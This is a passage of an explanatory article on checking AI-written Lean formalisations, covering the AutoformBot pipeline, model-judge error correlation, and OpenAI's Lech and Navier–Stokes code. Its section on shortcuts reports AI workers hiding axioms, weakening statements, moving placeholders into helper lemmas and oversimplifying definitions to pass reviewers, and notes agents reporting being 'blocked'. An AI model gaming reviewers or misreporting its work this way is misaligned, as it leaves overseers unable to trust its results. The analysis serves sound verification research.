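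4. If a task fails, a *trace analyzer* studies what went wrong and writes a guide that the next worker has to read.
5. Whenever new code enters the project, a *supervisor* has the affected statements graded and creates repair tasks for those that fail.

The reviewers' instructions address several of the problems in earlier projects. A reviewer must read the book itself and not rely on the worker's comments. Relying on such comments was the weakness of the audit of M2F. The reviewer must also treat extra hypotheses as "deviations, not justifications" and reject them unless the worker proves that they follow from the book's assumptions.

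The trace analyzer and the repair agents exist partly because the orchestrator got worse over long runs. As its context filled up, it wrote vague tasks or silently stopped assigning work on hard theorems.

For grading, a program first builds a *dependency graph* that records which definitions and theorems each result uses. It also attaches warning tags to suspicious patterns, and passes each warning on to every result that depends on the suspicious code. Judging by their descriptions, the tags would flag some of the earlier examples but not all:

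| Code | Tags that should apply |
|---|---|
| `four_primes` with the class `[PrimeSums]` | Assumption from a class defined in the project; class with no instances |
| `CongruentNumber := True` | Empty body |
| `four_primes` with the hypothesis `(h : ThreePrimes)` | None |

Tags don't fail a theorem by themselves, because many of these patterns have honest uses. They tell the model judges where to look.

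Three judges then grade each statement from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness to the book, one for the integrity of the proof, and one for the quality of the code. The statement needs at least 3 points from each judge to pass. The questions about faithfulness and proof integrity overlap. The faithfulness judge is instructed to give at most 2 points if it calls a discrepancy "meaningful" or "significant". Presumably someone added this rule after seeing judges describe a serious error and still pass the statement.

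A statement counts as a success if it is faithful and its own proof uses no illegitimate placeholder or axiom. Results that the book states without proof may be axioms. A theorem can pass even if it uses another target that is still unproved. For example, if `four_primes` used `three_primes` and only the proof of `three_primes` contained `sorry`, `three_primes` would fail and `four_primes` would succeed. This is a fair way to assign credit, but it means some "successful" theorems may still have `sorryAx` in their axiom lists.

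By this standard, AutoformBot formalised 2,855 of 4,007 statements, or 71%. The project has about 484,000 lines of Lean, and no book is complete. Results varied a lot by subject:

| Book or course | Statements formalised | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 99% |
| Algebraic Combinatorics | 37 of 39 | 95% |
| Number Theory I | 460 of 576 | 80% |
| Algebraic Geometry I | 112 of 186 | 60% |
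| Geometry of Manifolds | 40 of 72 | 56% |
| Representations of Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 40% |

Real Analysis needed only 2,224 lines, while Lie Groups needed more than 50,000 and used about a quarter of the computing for all 26 books. The team stopped work on a book when further successes became too expensive, so a larger budget would have raised the total somewhat.

### Shortcuts that get past a reviewer

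Rammal and colleagues report that workers found "creative ways" around the checks. They hid axioms deep in the code, weakened statements, and moved `sorry` into helper lemmas so that the main theorem looked finished. The most damaging shortcut was to oversimplify the definition of a complicated object, such as manifolds (the curved spaces of geometry) or schemes (the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry). If manifolds are defined wrongly, every later theorem about them is about a different object.

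The instructions for workers and reviewers list further tricks. One is to write a published theorem as a `def`, which names the statement without proving it, as `FermatClaim` does in the first section. Another is to prove only what the instructions call a "numerical shadow" of the theorem. For example, the book may construct a specific correspondence between two vector spaces, while the Lean code proves only that they have the same dimension.

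Stricter reviewing reduced the cheating, but workers then hid axioms in subtler ways. Rammal and colleagues call this an "adversarial dynamic" and responded with several layers of review. They give no counts, so it isn't clear how much cheating there was at any stage or how much got past review.

This can happen without a worker trying to deceive its reviewer, because a system that repeats a task until the reviewer approves the result selects for whatever the reviewer fails to notice. If a reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each disguised shortcut, a worker that submits ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Races between workers may make this worse, because a shortcut usually takes less time than a real proof. The same arithmetic applies to LeanFlow and FormaTheoria, which redraft a statement until a reviewer accepts it.

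Similarly, explaining exactly why a proof was rejected helps an honest worker fix it, but also shows a dishonest worker which way of hiding a flaw failed. The explanations are probably still worth keeping, because without them the honest worker has to guess what to fix.

### What the ablation measured

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to see how much worse the system performs. Rammal and colleagues ran ablations on the Algebraic Combinatorics notes, which have 39 targets. Each version of the system used Claude Opus 4.6, had three workers per task and could use up to 600 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

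| Version | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77% |
| Orchestrator can't revise its plan | 64% |
| No trace analyzer | 57% |
| No supervisor | 51% |

The supervisor made the largest difference, 26 percentage points, or about ten targets. That is plausible, since without it the orchestrator wasn't told which finished statements were bad. But AutoformBot's own judges graded all four versions, and the supervisor uses the same judges to decide what needs repair. Agents in the full system could therefore revise their work using feedback from the judges that would grade it. The ten extra targets may reflect a mix of better mathematics and work fitted to those judges.

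The experiment measures how many targets each version completed, not how much cheating the system prevented. Measuring that would require collecting the shortcuts that workers attempted and counting how many survived with and without each check. Every version included the reviewers, so the experiment gives no estimate of what they contributed. It also covers only one short book. Human experts who read the finished formalisation of these notes considered most of it solid, which is some reassurance about the judges.

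The choice of model mattered more than any of these parts. In another comparison on the same notes, with one worker per task and 1,200 million tokens, the system completed 92% of the targets with Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How much does another judge add?

Every workflow in this section depends on models that judge other models' work. There are two popular ways to make their verdicts more reliable.

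In back-translation, a translator that hasn't seen the source puts the formal statement back into ordinary language, so it can't read the intended meaning into the code. But errors can disappear in the translation. A translator could render `goldbach_minus` as "every even number n from 6 onwards has primes p and q with p + q − n = 0". This matches the code word for word, but a judge who reads it as ordinary arithmetic will accept it as Goldbach's conjecture. To reveal the error, the translator would have to add that subtraction stops at zero.

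There is little evidence on whether back-translation works better than a direct comparison. Meek and colleagues used both, but humans checked only the results of the direct comparison.

The other remedy is to add judges, preferably from different companies. If judges made mistakes independently, a majority of nine would almost never be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether judges' mistakes are independent, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

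The nine judges tended to fail on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with average correlation r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

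Two other papers report the same problem in different settings. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses model judges to check labels for online shopping, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies judges that choose the better of two answers.

| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

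Using judges from different model families helps, but only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between two judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, a same-family pair is worth 1.3 independent votes and a mixed pair 1.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors.

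Extra judges can be more useful than these numbers suggest, because most formalisation projects require every judge to accept a statement rather than taking a majority vote. If each judge misses 10% of bad statements and the judges are independent, two judges would both miss only 1%. If their misses are as correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges, they both miss about 4.5%, so the second judge still catches more than half of the bad statements that the first one lets through.

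It is also unclear whether a panel beats its best member. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%, and on two related datasets the best judge scored clearly higher than the panel. But identifying the best judge requires human labels. In *SynthAVE*, the panel outperformed every individual judge.

None of the three papers tested judges on Lean. The sentence pairs were often ambiguous even to people, and some of the models are old, so the correlation for Lean statements could be higher or lower. A human check by Zhang and colleagues, the closest evidence, found few errors among the translations that both of their judges had accepted. Two judges from different companies can therefore do fairly well on short textbook statements.

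AutoformBot's workers, reviewers and judges all run on Claude Opus 4.6 by default, so if a worker misreads a definition, there is a good chance that the judge will too. A check that doesn't depend on how a model reads the statement, such as using the theorem in a later proof, may be more useful than another judge.

### Which practices has anyone tested?

These projects ran few controlled tests, in which one practice changes and everything else stays the same. Only one of them had people judge whether the statements were faithful.

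| Practice | Controlled test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Model review before approval | FormaTheoria, ten statements | Faithfulness, judged by people |
| Grading and repair after each change | AutoformBot, one set of notes | Completion, judged by its own models |
| Proving statements one at a time from a queue | LeanFlow, two papers | Completion and cost |
| Freezing statements | None | |
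| Reviewers with a fresh context | None | |
| Reviewing only selected claims | None | |

For the first test, Nie and colleagues chose ten definitions and theorems at random from their sources and had GPT-5.6 Sol translate them under four conditions. Without review, 6 of the 10 translations were correct. With a reviewer that could only accept or reject, 7 were correct. When the reviewer also had to explain its objections, 9 were correct. All 10 were correct after the system had improved the reviewer's checklist using mistakes from earlier runs.

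The trend is encouraging, and it makes sense that explanations help more than bare rejections, but ten items is a very small sample. Four translations went from wrong to right between the first condition and the last. If review had no effect and these four results had changed by chance, all four changes would be improvements one time in sixteen. The improved checklist also came from work on the same body of literature, so it may do less well elsewhere. Review with explanations used almost three times as many tokens as no review.

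According to the project's records, reviewers sent back the first translation for 11 of the 14 sections in the first part of Peterfalvi's book, so they didn't just approve everything. Nie and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish whether the rejections were right or whether the accepted versions were free of errors.

Milikić and colleagues gave every version of LeanFlow the same reviewed statements and varied only the queue and the proving tools. With Kimi-K2.6, a weaker model, every run without the queue failed to finish within 2,000 model calls. With GPT-5.5, every version finished. This is evidence that the queue helps a weaker model complete its proofs. Because review and freezing were the same throughout, the experiment didn't test their effects.

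The case for freezing therefore rests on practitioners' experience and on the argument that an agent can't weaken a theorem unnoticed if a program compares every statement and definition with the approved version. That argument doesn't need an experiment to support it, but an experiment could measure the side effects of freezing. Agents that can't weaken a hard theorem may declare more axioms or give up more often, and a wrong statement may survive longer once a reviewer has approved it.

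## What must people still read?

A person who wants to rely on a formalisation doesn't have to read most of it, but programs can't do all the checking. Kevin Buzzard's Xena post of November 2026 sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
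2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Programs can do most of the checking for the last three. Comparator helps with the third, and de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with Lean's own kernel and four others.

For a very large project, even the second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The code compiled there, though it took nearly twenty times as long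 as Mathlib, according to The Next Web. Buzzard also had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he read the roughly 100 lines it found, which only defined a convenient tactic. Most readers don't have access to such a machine, so they have to take someone else's word that a project of this size compiles.

Only the first question needs a reader. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applied all four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Recent Lean releases had broken two of the files, but after repairs that left the statements unchanged, all 26 passed every kernel check. Kernel checks cannot detect errors in how a page describes its file. Agents that compared the pages with the code found 13 sentences that claimed more than the files prove. They also found 20 smaller discrepancies, mostly cases where a file proves something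 about its own definition and the page describes the real object. The agents were AI models, so they may have missed some errors.

### The definitions behind one theorem

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the first question takes a few minutes. Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme.

A *group* is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, made up of 18 infinite families and 26 other groups, called *sporadic*. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days to prove that the list is complete.

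In outline, the statement looks like this:

```
theorem classification (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G] [IsSimpleGroup G] :
    OnTheList G
```

Mathlib defines everything in the square brackets. The difficulty is in `OnTheList`, which stands here for the definitions of all the families and sporadic groups. Buzzard reports that the file with the real statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and that about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter.

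That is only one in every 7,700 lines of the project, but some of these lines describe very complicated objects. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and Robert Griess constructed it in 1980 using an algebra with 196,884 dimensions. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

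### Is the proof evidence for the statement?

Buzzard argues that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a classification, even though the kernel would also accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

Take a much smaller classification, the theorem that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7. Suppose an agent gets the list wrong:

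| List in the formal statement | Can Lean accept a proof? | Is the list right? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | yes | yes |
| 2, 3, 5, 9 | no, because 7 is missing | no |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | yes | no |
| Every number below 10 | yes | no |

A proof that a list contains every prime rules out a list that omits one, but not a list that also includes numbers that aren't prime. Likewise, if Tau Ceti's definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the theorem's list of finite simple groups. The theorem would then be false, and the agents could not have proved it without a bug in Lean.

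For the sporadic groups, one can go a step further. The second list in the table shows that if there are only four places, a wrong number takes the place of a prime. The same applies to 26 places for 26 sporadic groups, if two conditions hold:

- Each of the 26 entries describes exactly one group.
- The definitions of the infinite families don't let in any sporadic group by mistake.

The proof then guarantees that every sporadic group has an entry, which leaves no room for a wrong one. At worst, two groups could have swapped names. A reader would therefore only have to check that each sporadic group's definition singles out one group, without comparing it with the literature. A definition that builds a group from specific matrices does so automatically, but one that lists properties may not. For example, two different simple groups have 20,160 elements.

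The infinite families need closer reading, because the proof could still succeed if a definition were too broad. Sixteen of them are families of *groups of Lie type*, which mathematicians construct over finite number systems, often as groups of matrices. If an agent defined one of these families as "any group of invertible matrices over a finite number system", the family would contain a copy of every finite group, because one can write a group's elements as permutations and the permutations as matrices. The whole classification would then follow in a few lines.

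The size of the proof makes such a loophole less likely, since agents that had found it wouldn't have needed 43.1 million lines. But they might not have looked for one. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe giving the agents an initial plan based on the published proof. Agents following that plan could have done all the hard work without noticing that the statement had become easy to prove.

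Comparing the definitions with an independent set would be a better test. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves the size and simplicity of each group. If someone proved in Lean that these groups are the same as Tau Ceti's, a mistake would survive only if both projects had made it. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster, would need a different check.

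Buzzard's argument works less well for most other theorems. It relies on mathematicians already knowing the right list, and on the theorem being false if anything on that list is omitted. If a result is new, a small change to its statement may give another true theorem that is easier to prove. Lean's acceptance then doesn't show which of the two the agent has proved.

### Lean code for a different theorem

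OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 consisted of 722 articles with new mathematical results. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code. In around 38 of these (13%), the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem.

One of the 38 is about Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The conjecture is that a ring's *multiplicity*, a number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point, can't go down when one passes to another ring in a certain well-behaved way. OpenAI's paper claims to prove this in full generality. However, the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement.

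The file is in the `ComparatorChallenges` folder, so it is presumably a reference file for Comparator. If so, a successful run would confirm only the corollary.

Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It released the code to accompany the papers, and his impression is that the company published while some formalisations were still incomplete. The gap was therefore not concealed, but readers who see Lean code next to a paper may assume that Lean has checked the main result. A Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which is about describing spaces algebraically, has the same limitation.

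The figure of 38 counts only papers whose main theorem is missing from the code, so it is not an error rate for the release. In the other 250 or so, the code could still contain an extra hypothesis or a bad definition, and for many papers nobody had yet worked through all four questions. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect failures. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the 722 papers, none of which had Lean code.

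### An expert reads an agent's code twice

For some purposes, the main statement isn't enough. Anyone who wants to build on a formalisation also has to understand its intermediate definitions and lemmas. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, examined how well agents write these. (Both also contributed to Axiom's classification.)

Ilin and Nugent chose Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. *Cohomology* assigns to a space a sequence of groups that measure how local data on the space can fail to fit together. The theorem is that for a broad class of spaces, all the groups numbered above the space's dimension are zero. Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement themselves and used only Mathlib's definitions, so that an agent couldn't make the theorem trivial with a definition of its own. They then gave Claude Code a textbook proof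 to follow.

Claude Code took nine active days, from 27 March to 4 April 2026, to produce a version of about 5,000 lines without placeholders. Harmonic's prover Aristotle helped with some lemmas. One of the two researchers, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, spent a week reviewing the code as if it were a contribution to a library. Claude and Codex spent about two weeks working through the resulting checklist, and then the expert reviewed the code again.

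| Criticism in the first review | Result in the second review |
|---|---|
| Confusing file names and organisation | Fixed |
| Lemmas too specific to reuse | Agents made all the requested changes but found hardly any others themselves |
| Proofs that kept unpacking the definition of cohomology | Later files were cleaner, but the new collection of lemmas was bloated |
| Long proofs that were hard to read | Better in some files, still bad in others |
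| Dozens of narrow or unnecessary definitions | No noticeable improvement |

The agents did well when a request had a clear end point. In the first version, for instance, several lemmas about *exact sequences*, chains of maps that fit together in a certain way, needlessly assumed that the sequence came from one particular construction. The agents removed that assumption when the reviewer asked. In other places, an agent had set out to prove x = y but proved only "if x = 0, then y = 0", because the rest of the proof needed nothing more. The agents fixed this too, even where it meant changing a lot of other code.

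They were much worse at choosing definitions. Of the 62 they wrote, the expert considered only one well made. It filled a gap in Mathlib, which had a construction for open sets but not for closed ones. Most of the others were written only to complete one proof. One duplicated a definition already in Mathlib and had a long name that mentioned cohomology and two other unrelated notions. Another was just a new name for the statement that n is less than the dimension of the space.

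These are mostly faults of design. The main theorem's statement doesn't use any of the 61 criticised definitions, so they couldn't change its meaning, and a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can ignore them. But if a main theorem does depend on such definitions, someone has to work out what each one means, because its name may be misleading. The first review gives a rough idea of the work involved, since the expert took a week to review code slightly shorter than the classification's essential definitions. However, checking what definitions mean is a different task from reviewing them for a library, and could take more or less time.

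During long runs, the agents increasingly reported that they were "blocked", so the researchers forbade them to say so and told them to fill the placeholders themselves. The statement to be proved was fixed in this project. Such instructions could be riskier where agents also write the statement, because they could weaken it.

The study covers one theorem, and the only reviewer was one of its authors, who knew which version was which. The agents are also out of date. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the quality of AI-generated Lean code improved dramatically between February and November 2026. The experiment is worth repeating with current models to see whether their definitions have improved too.

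### How much Lean does a reader need?

Taylor, who studies functional analysis and differential equations, took a Lean course at ETH Zürich in autumn 2025. He missed several lectures and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class, but about ten hours of teaching were enough for him to check with confidence that AI-written formalisations of his own papers were correct. More than a dozen other researchers in his field have since had their papers verified in Lean.

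The mathematician Timothy Chow was more pessimistic in the discussion that Rute started in December 2025. He thought the average referee would find it very hard to check that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, even when the author is honest and cooperative. Elliot Glazer suspected that the best advice for a confused referee was still to consult a Lean expert.

Both views can be right. Taylor was reading about his own results, so he knew every assumption and would probably notice a missing one. A referee has to learn the mathematics and decode the Lean at the same time. But Taylor reports only his confidence, without measuring how many errors he would catch, and Zhang and colleagues' reviewers disagreed widely about even a short statement. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants errors in formal statements and counts how many a mathematician with ten hours of training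 finds.

Liehr and colleagues use a game of this kind for teaching. They ask a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, then try to find the wrong one. A research group could keep score to learn which errors its members tend to overlook.

### A reading procedure

The following steps combine the beginner's guide by Liehr and colleagues with advice from Rute's discussion and the tests that exposed earlier errors:

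1. Write down the paper's main theorem, including any assumptions the paper makes earlier on, and find the formal theorem that is supposed to match it. If there isn't one, as with Lech's conjecture, the code can at best confirm a different result.
2. Build the project in a sandbox, using the same version of Lean as its authors. Rute's first piece of advice is to make sure the code compiles, because many AI-written proofs don't. The version matters because a new release can break old code or change its list of axioms. Artificial Wasteland found eight theorems that began to list the axiom of choice after an update to Lean, though their files hadn't changed.
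3. Print the axioms of the main theorem. Look up every axiom beyond the three standard ones, and check whether the paper really cites that result and under what conditions.
4. Read all the hypotheses, including those in square brackets and in any `variable` lines higher up in the file. For each hypothesis, find the place where the paper makes the same assumption. This would expose the versions of `four_primes` that assume Helfgott's theorem.
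5. Read the conclusion and tick off each part of the published theorem. Uniqueness, the second direction of an equivalence and the order of "for all" and "there is" are easy to miss.
6. Look up every definition that the statement uses and Mathlib doesn't contain, then the definitions behind those, until only Mathlib's are left. Joseph Myers pointed out in the discussion that a definition needs enough lemmas about it before people can be confident that it means what they intended. If there are none, test it on a known example and a known non-example.
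7. Ask someone who hasn't seen the code to write a reference statement from the paper, if possible using only Mathlib's definitions, and have a second person check it. Derive it from the project's theorem if the wording differs, then run Comparator.

How much to check depends on who wrote the code and what they are claiming. Chow recommends first deciding what kind of adversary to guard against, because nobody can defend against all of them. An author checking a formalisation of their own paper could reasonably stop after the sixth step. For an AI-generated solution to a famous open problem, the seventh step and rechecking the proof with several kernels are both worth the trouble.

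## Does a Lean proof confirm the published argument?

OpenAI's Lean code for Lech's conjecture proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. If a formal statement correctly expresses the paper's theorem, someone has read all its definitions, and several kernels accept the proof, then the theorem is true. The paper's proof could still be wrong, because an agent can prove the right theorem by an argument that has little to do with the text it was asked to formalise.

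Mathematicians need to know about both. They read proofs to learn methods, and they cite lemmas as well as main theorems. A false lemma can mislead people even if it appears in the proof of a true theorem.

### A wrong proof with a correct Lean version

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, factoring the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claiming that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1.

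They gave the proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean, as code that compiles. The model found the right factorisation and returned a correct proof, along these lines:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

Someone who checks only that the code compiles could conclude that Lean has confirmed the written proof.

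In their second example, the written proof is correct. The theorem is that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative if A is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof skips this step and uses the fact that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), that sum is 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18. The Lean code could have been exactly the same even if the written proof had made a mistake in the change of coordinates.

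The usual workflow makes such substitutions likely. An agent revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and no step checks that proof against the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the agent can succeed only by proving the theorem another way.

| What the agent did with a written step | Theorem | Written step |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | proved | confirmed |
| Replaced it with another argument | proved | unchecked |
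| Repaired it | proved | wrong as written |

Comparator accepts the code in all three cases, because it compares only the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it.

People also replace steps when they formalise proofs. Lee works on a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. One part of her published proof relies on technical results that would take a long time to formalise, so the team found a more direct argument for the same claim. Lee reports the change, so readers know which part of the published proof Lean hasn't checked. For the related theorem in 24 dimensions, the company Math, Inc. gave its system only the paper, and the system turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean, according to Scientific American. The code has since been verified, but this confirms the paper's argument only as far as the code follows it.

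### Two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to decide whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. The proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth force, and reaches unbounded speeds in a finite time. An internal system found the argument about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

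OpenAI published a paper and a repository of Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with their closest counterparts in the code. They used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies and also read the code themselves.

The first estimate is in Lemma 8.6, which is about solving the equation Nφ = F. Here N takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction on a *torus*, a square with opposite edges joined. The solution φ can be rougher than F, so the lemma uses more derivatives of F to bound those of φ. To control m derivatives of φ, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses m + 5.

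Both numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves. The more derivatives of F are bounded, the faster the waves' amplitudes shrink as their frequency rises. Solving the equation weakens this decay by one power of the frequency, and taking m derivatives weakens it by another m powers. In two dimensions, the remaining decay must have a power greater than 2 for the sum to be finite.

| | Paper | Lean code |
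|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of F | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Powers lost by solving the equation | 1 | 1 |
| Powers lost by taking m derivatives | m | m |
| Powers left | 3 | 4 |

Three powers are enough, so this difference doesn't suggest a mistake in the paper. The Lean code relies on a helper lemma that leaves four, which makes the estimate slightly weaker. The final Lean proof still works with the weaker estimate because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in several other Lean lemmas.

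The second estimate, numbered (10.19), is part of a proof that two solutions with certain properties must have the same velocity. The paper calls the difference between their velocities w and shows that w is zero. On the way, it has to bound a term that involves the pressure in a region of size R. The two versions differ in several ways:

- The paper's bound depends on a quantity B, which measures the size of w in the region. The Lean bound also depends on A, which measures how quickly w changes from point to point. The paper has an inequality that relates A and B, but one can't use it to recover the written bound from the Lean one.
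- The paper cites a theorem about *Riesz transforms*, operators that help to recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem, which it combines with a *Sobolev inequality*, a bound on the size of a function in terms of its derivative. That derivative is where A comes from.
- The paper's bound holds at almost every time, and the Lean bound holds at every time. In this respect the Lean version is stronger.

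Like Lee's team, the agent may have chosen to avoid a result that would have been tedious to formalise. Bastounis and colleagues don't know its reasons, and the code doesn't record them.

Both differences affect how the theorem is proved but not the theorem itself. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. In the README of its *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, OpenAI describes two final theorems, one for fluid filling all of space and one for a fluid that repeats periodically. It identifies them with alternatives C and D in the Clay Institute's official description and links to instructions for checking them with Comparator. The project uses Lean 4.34.0-rc2, which includes the fixes for the flaws of summer 2026.

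We can still learn something about a written proof's correctness from a correct formal proof, so Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they write that we learn nothing from it. A proof of a false theorem must contain an error, and the Lean code shows that the paper's theorem is true. Any lemma that the code states exactly as the paper does is also true. In both examples, the code has a recognisable counterpart of the written step, with the same purpose, which is some evidence that the paper's plan works. None of this guarantees that every written step is right, as the polynomial shows.

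Bastounis and colleagues also warn that there may be more mismatches, since checking even two took a lot of time. They consider substantial mistranslations very likely in a similar pair of proofs that OpenAI released for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. However, they base this on a preliminary look and give no examples.

### What OpenAI and its critics disagree about

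The full headline of Reed (2026), *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*, overstates the finding by calling the mismatch a "Proof Error". The article quotes Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong." Hansen added that they weren't calling it correct either, and that both proofs may well solve the problem. The lemma with the weaker bound doesn't match the paper, but Lean has checked that the lemma is true.

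According to Reed, OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical. OpenAI's README is less definite, promising Lean formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers. The code fulfils that promise if "results" means the main theorems, but if the word includes every numbered lemma, at least two estimates are missing in the form the paper gives them. The announcement, in which OpenAI offers "a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean", doesn't settle which meaning is intended. OpenAI wrote both texts before the criticism.

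OpenAI has a good case on the main point. The prize problem is about whether a statement is true, and a Lean proof of a faithful statement settles that regardless of how the paper is written. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute this, but they object to treating the paper as already checked, and Circelli told Reed that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review". They want referees to read the paper as carefully as any other, which seems right if people will learn from it or reuse its lemmas.

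Benjamin Friedman, writing on Proofs and Prompts, describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who defends a claim and a sceptic who keeps raising objections. He thinks mathematicians sharpen their intuitions by taking part in it. A Lean certificate can convince them that a theorem is true without giving them any of that practice, which would be a loss even if the code followed the paper line by line.

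A separate dispute concerns the theorem itself. According to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", apparently the external force that drives the fluid. A better formalisation couldn't resolve this, because the dispute is about whether the official problem is the right one to pose. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

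### Can any program translate all of mathematics faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a certain kind of perfect translator can't exist. Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook with a long list of polynomials, each with whole-number coefficients, a variable n and at least nine other variables. The textbook's author picks one polynomial and defines s as the smallest natural number n for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

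The remark is trivial if r exists. But r exists only if s does, and there may be no n for which the equation lacks a solution. With the simpler polynomial x + y − n, for example, the equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so neither s nor r exists.

A Lean version can compile anyway. Mathlib has a function that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers. If the set is empty, the function returns 0 by convention. Like the convention for division by zero, this gives a value to an expression that has none in the textbook. The code therefore sets s = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

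A faithful translator therefore has to work out whether s exists. We can gauge how hard that is by comparing it with the *halting problem*, which is to decide for any given program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in all cases. An *oracle* for the halting problem is a hypothetical device that always gives the right answer.

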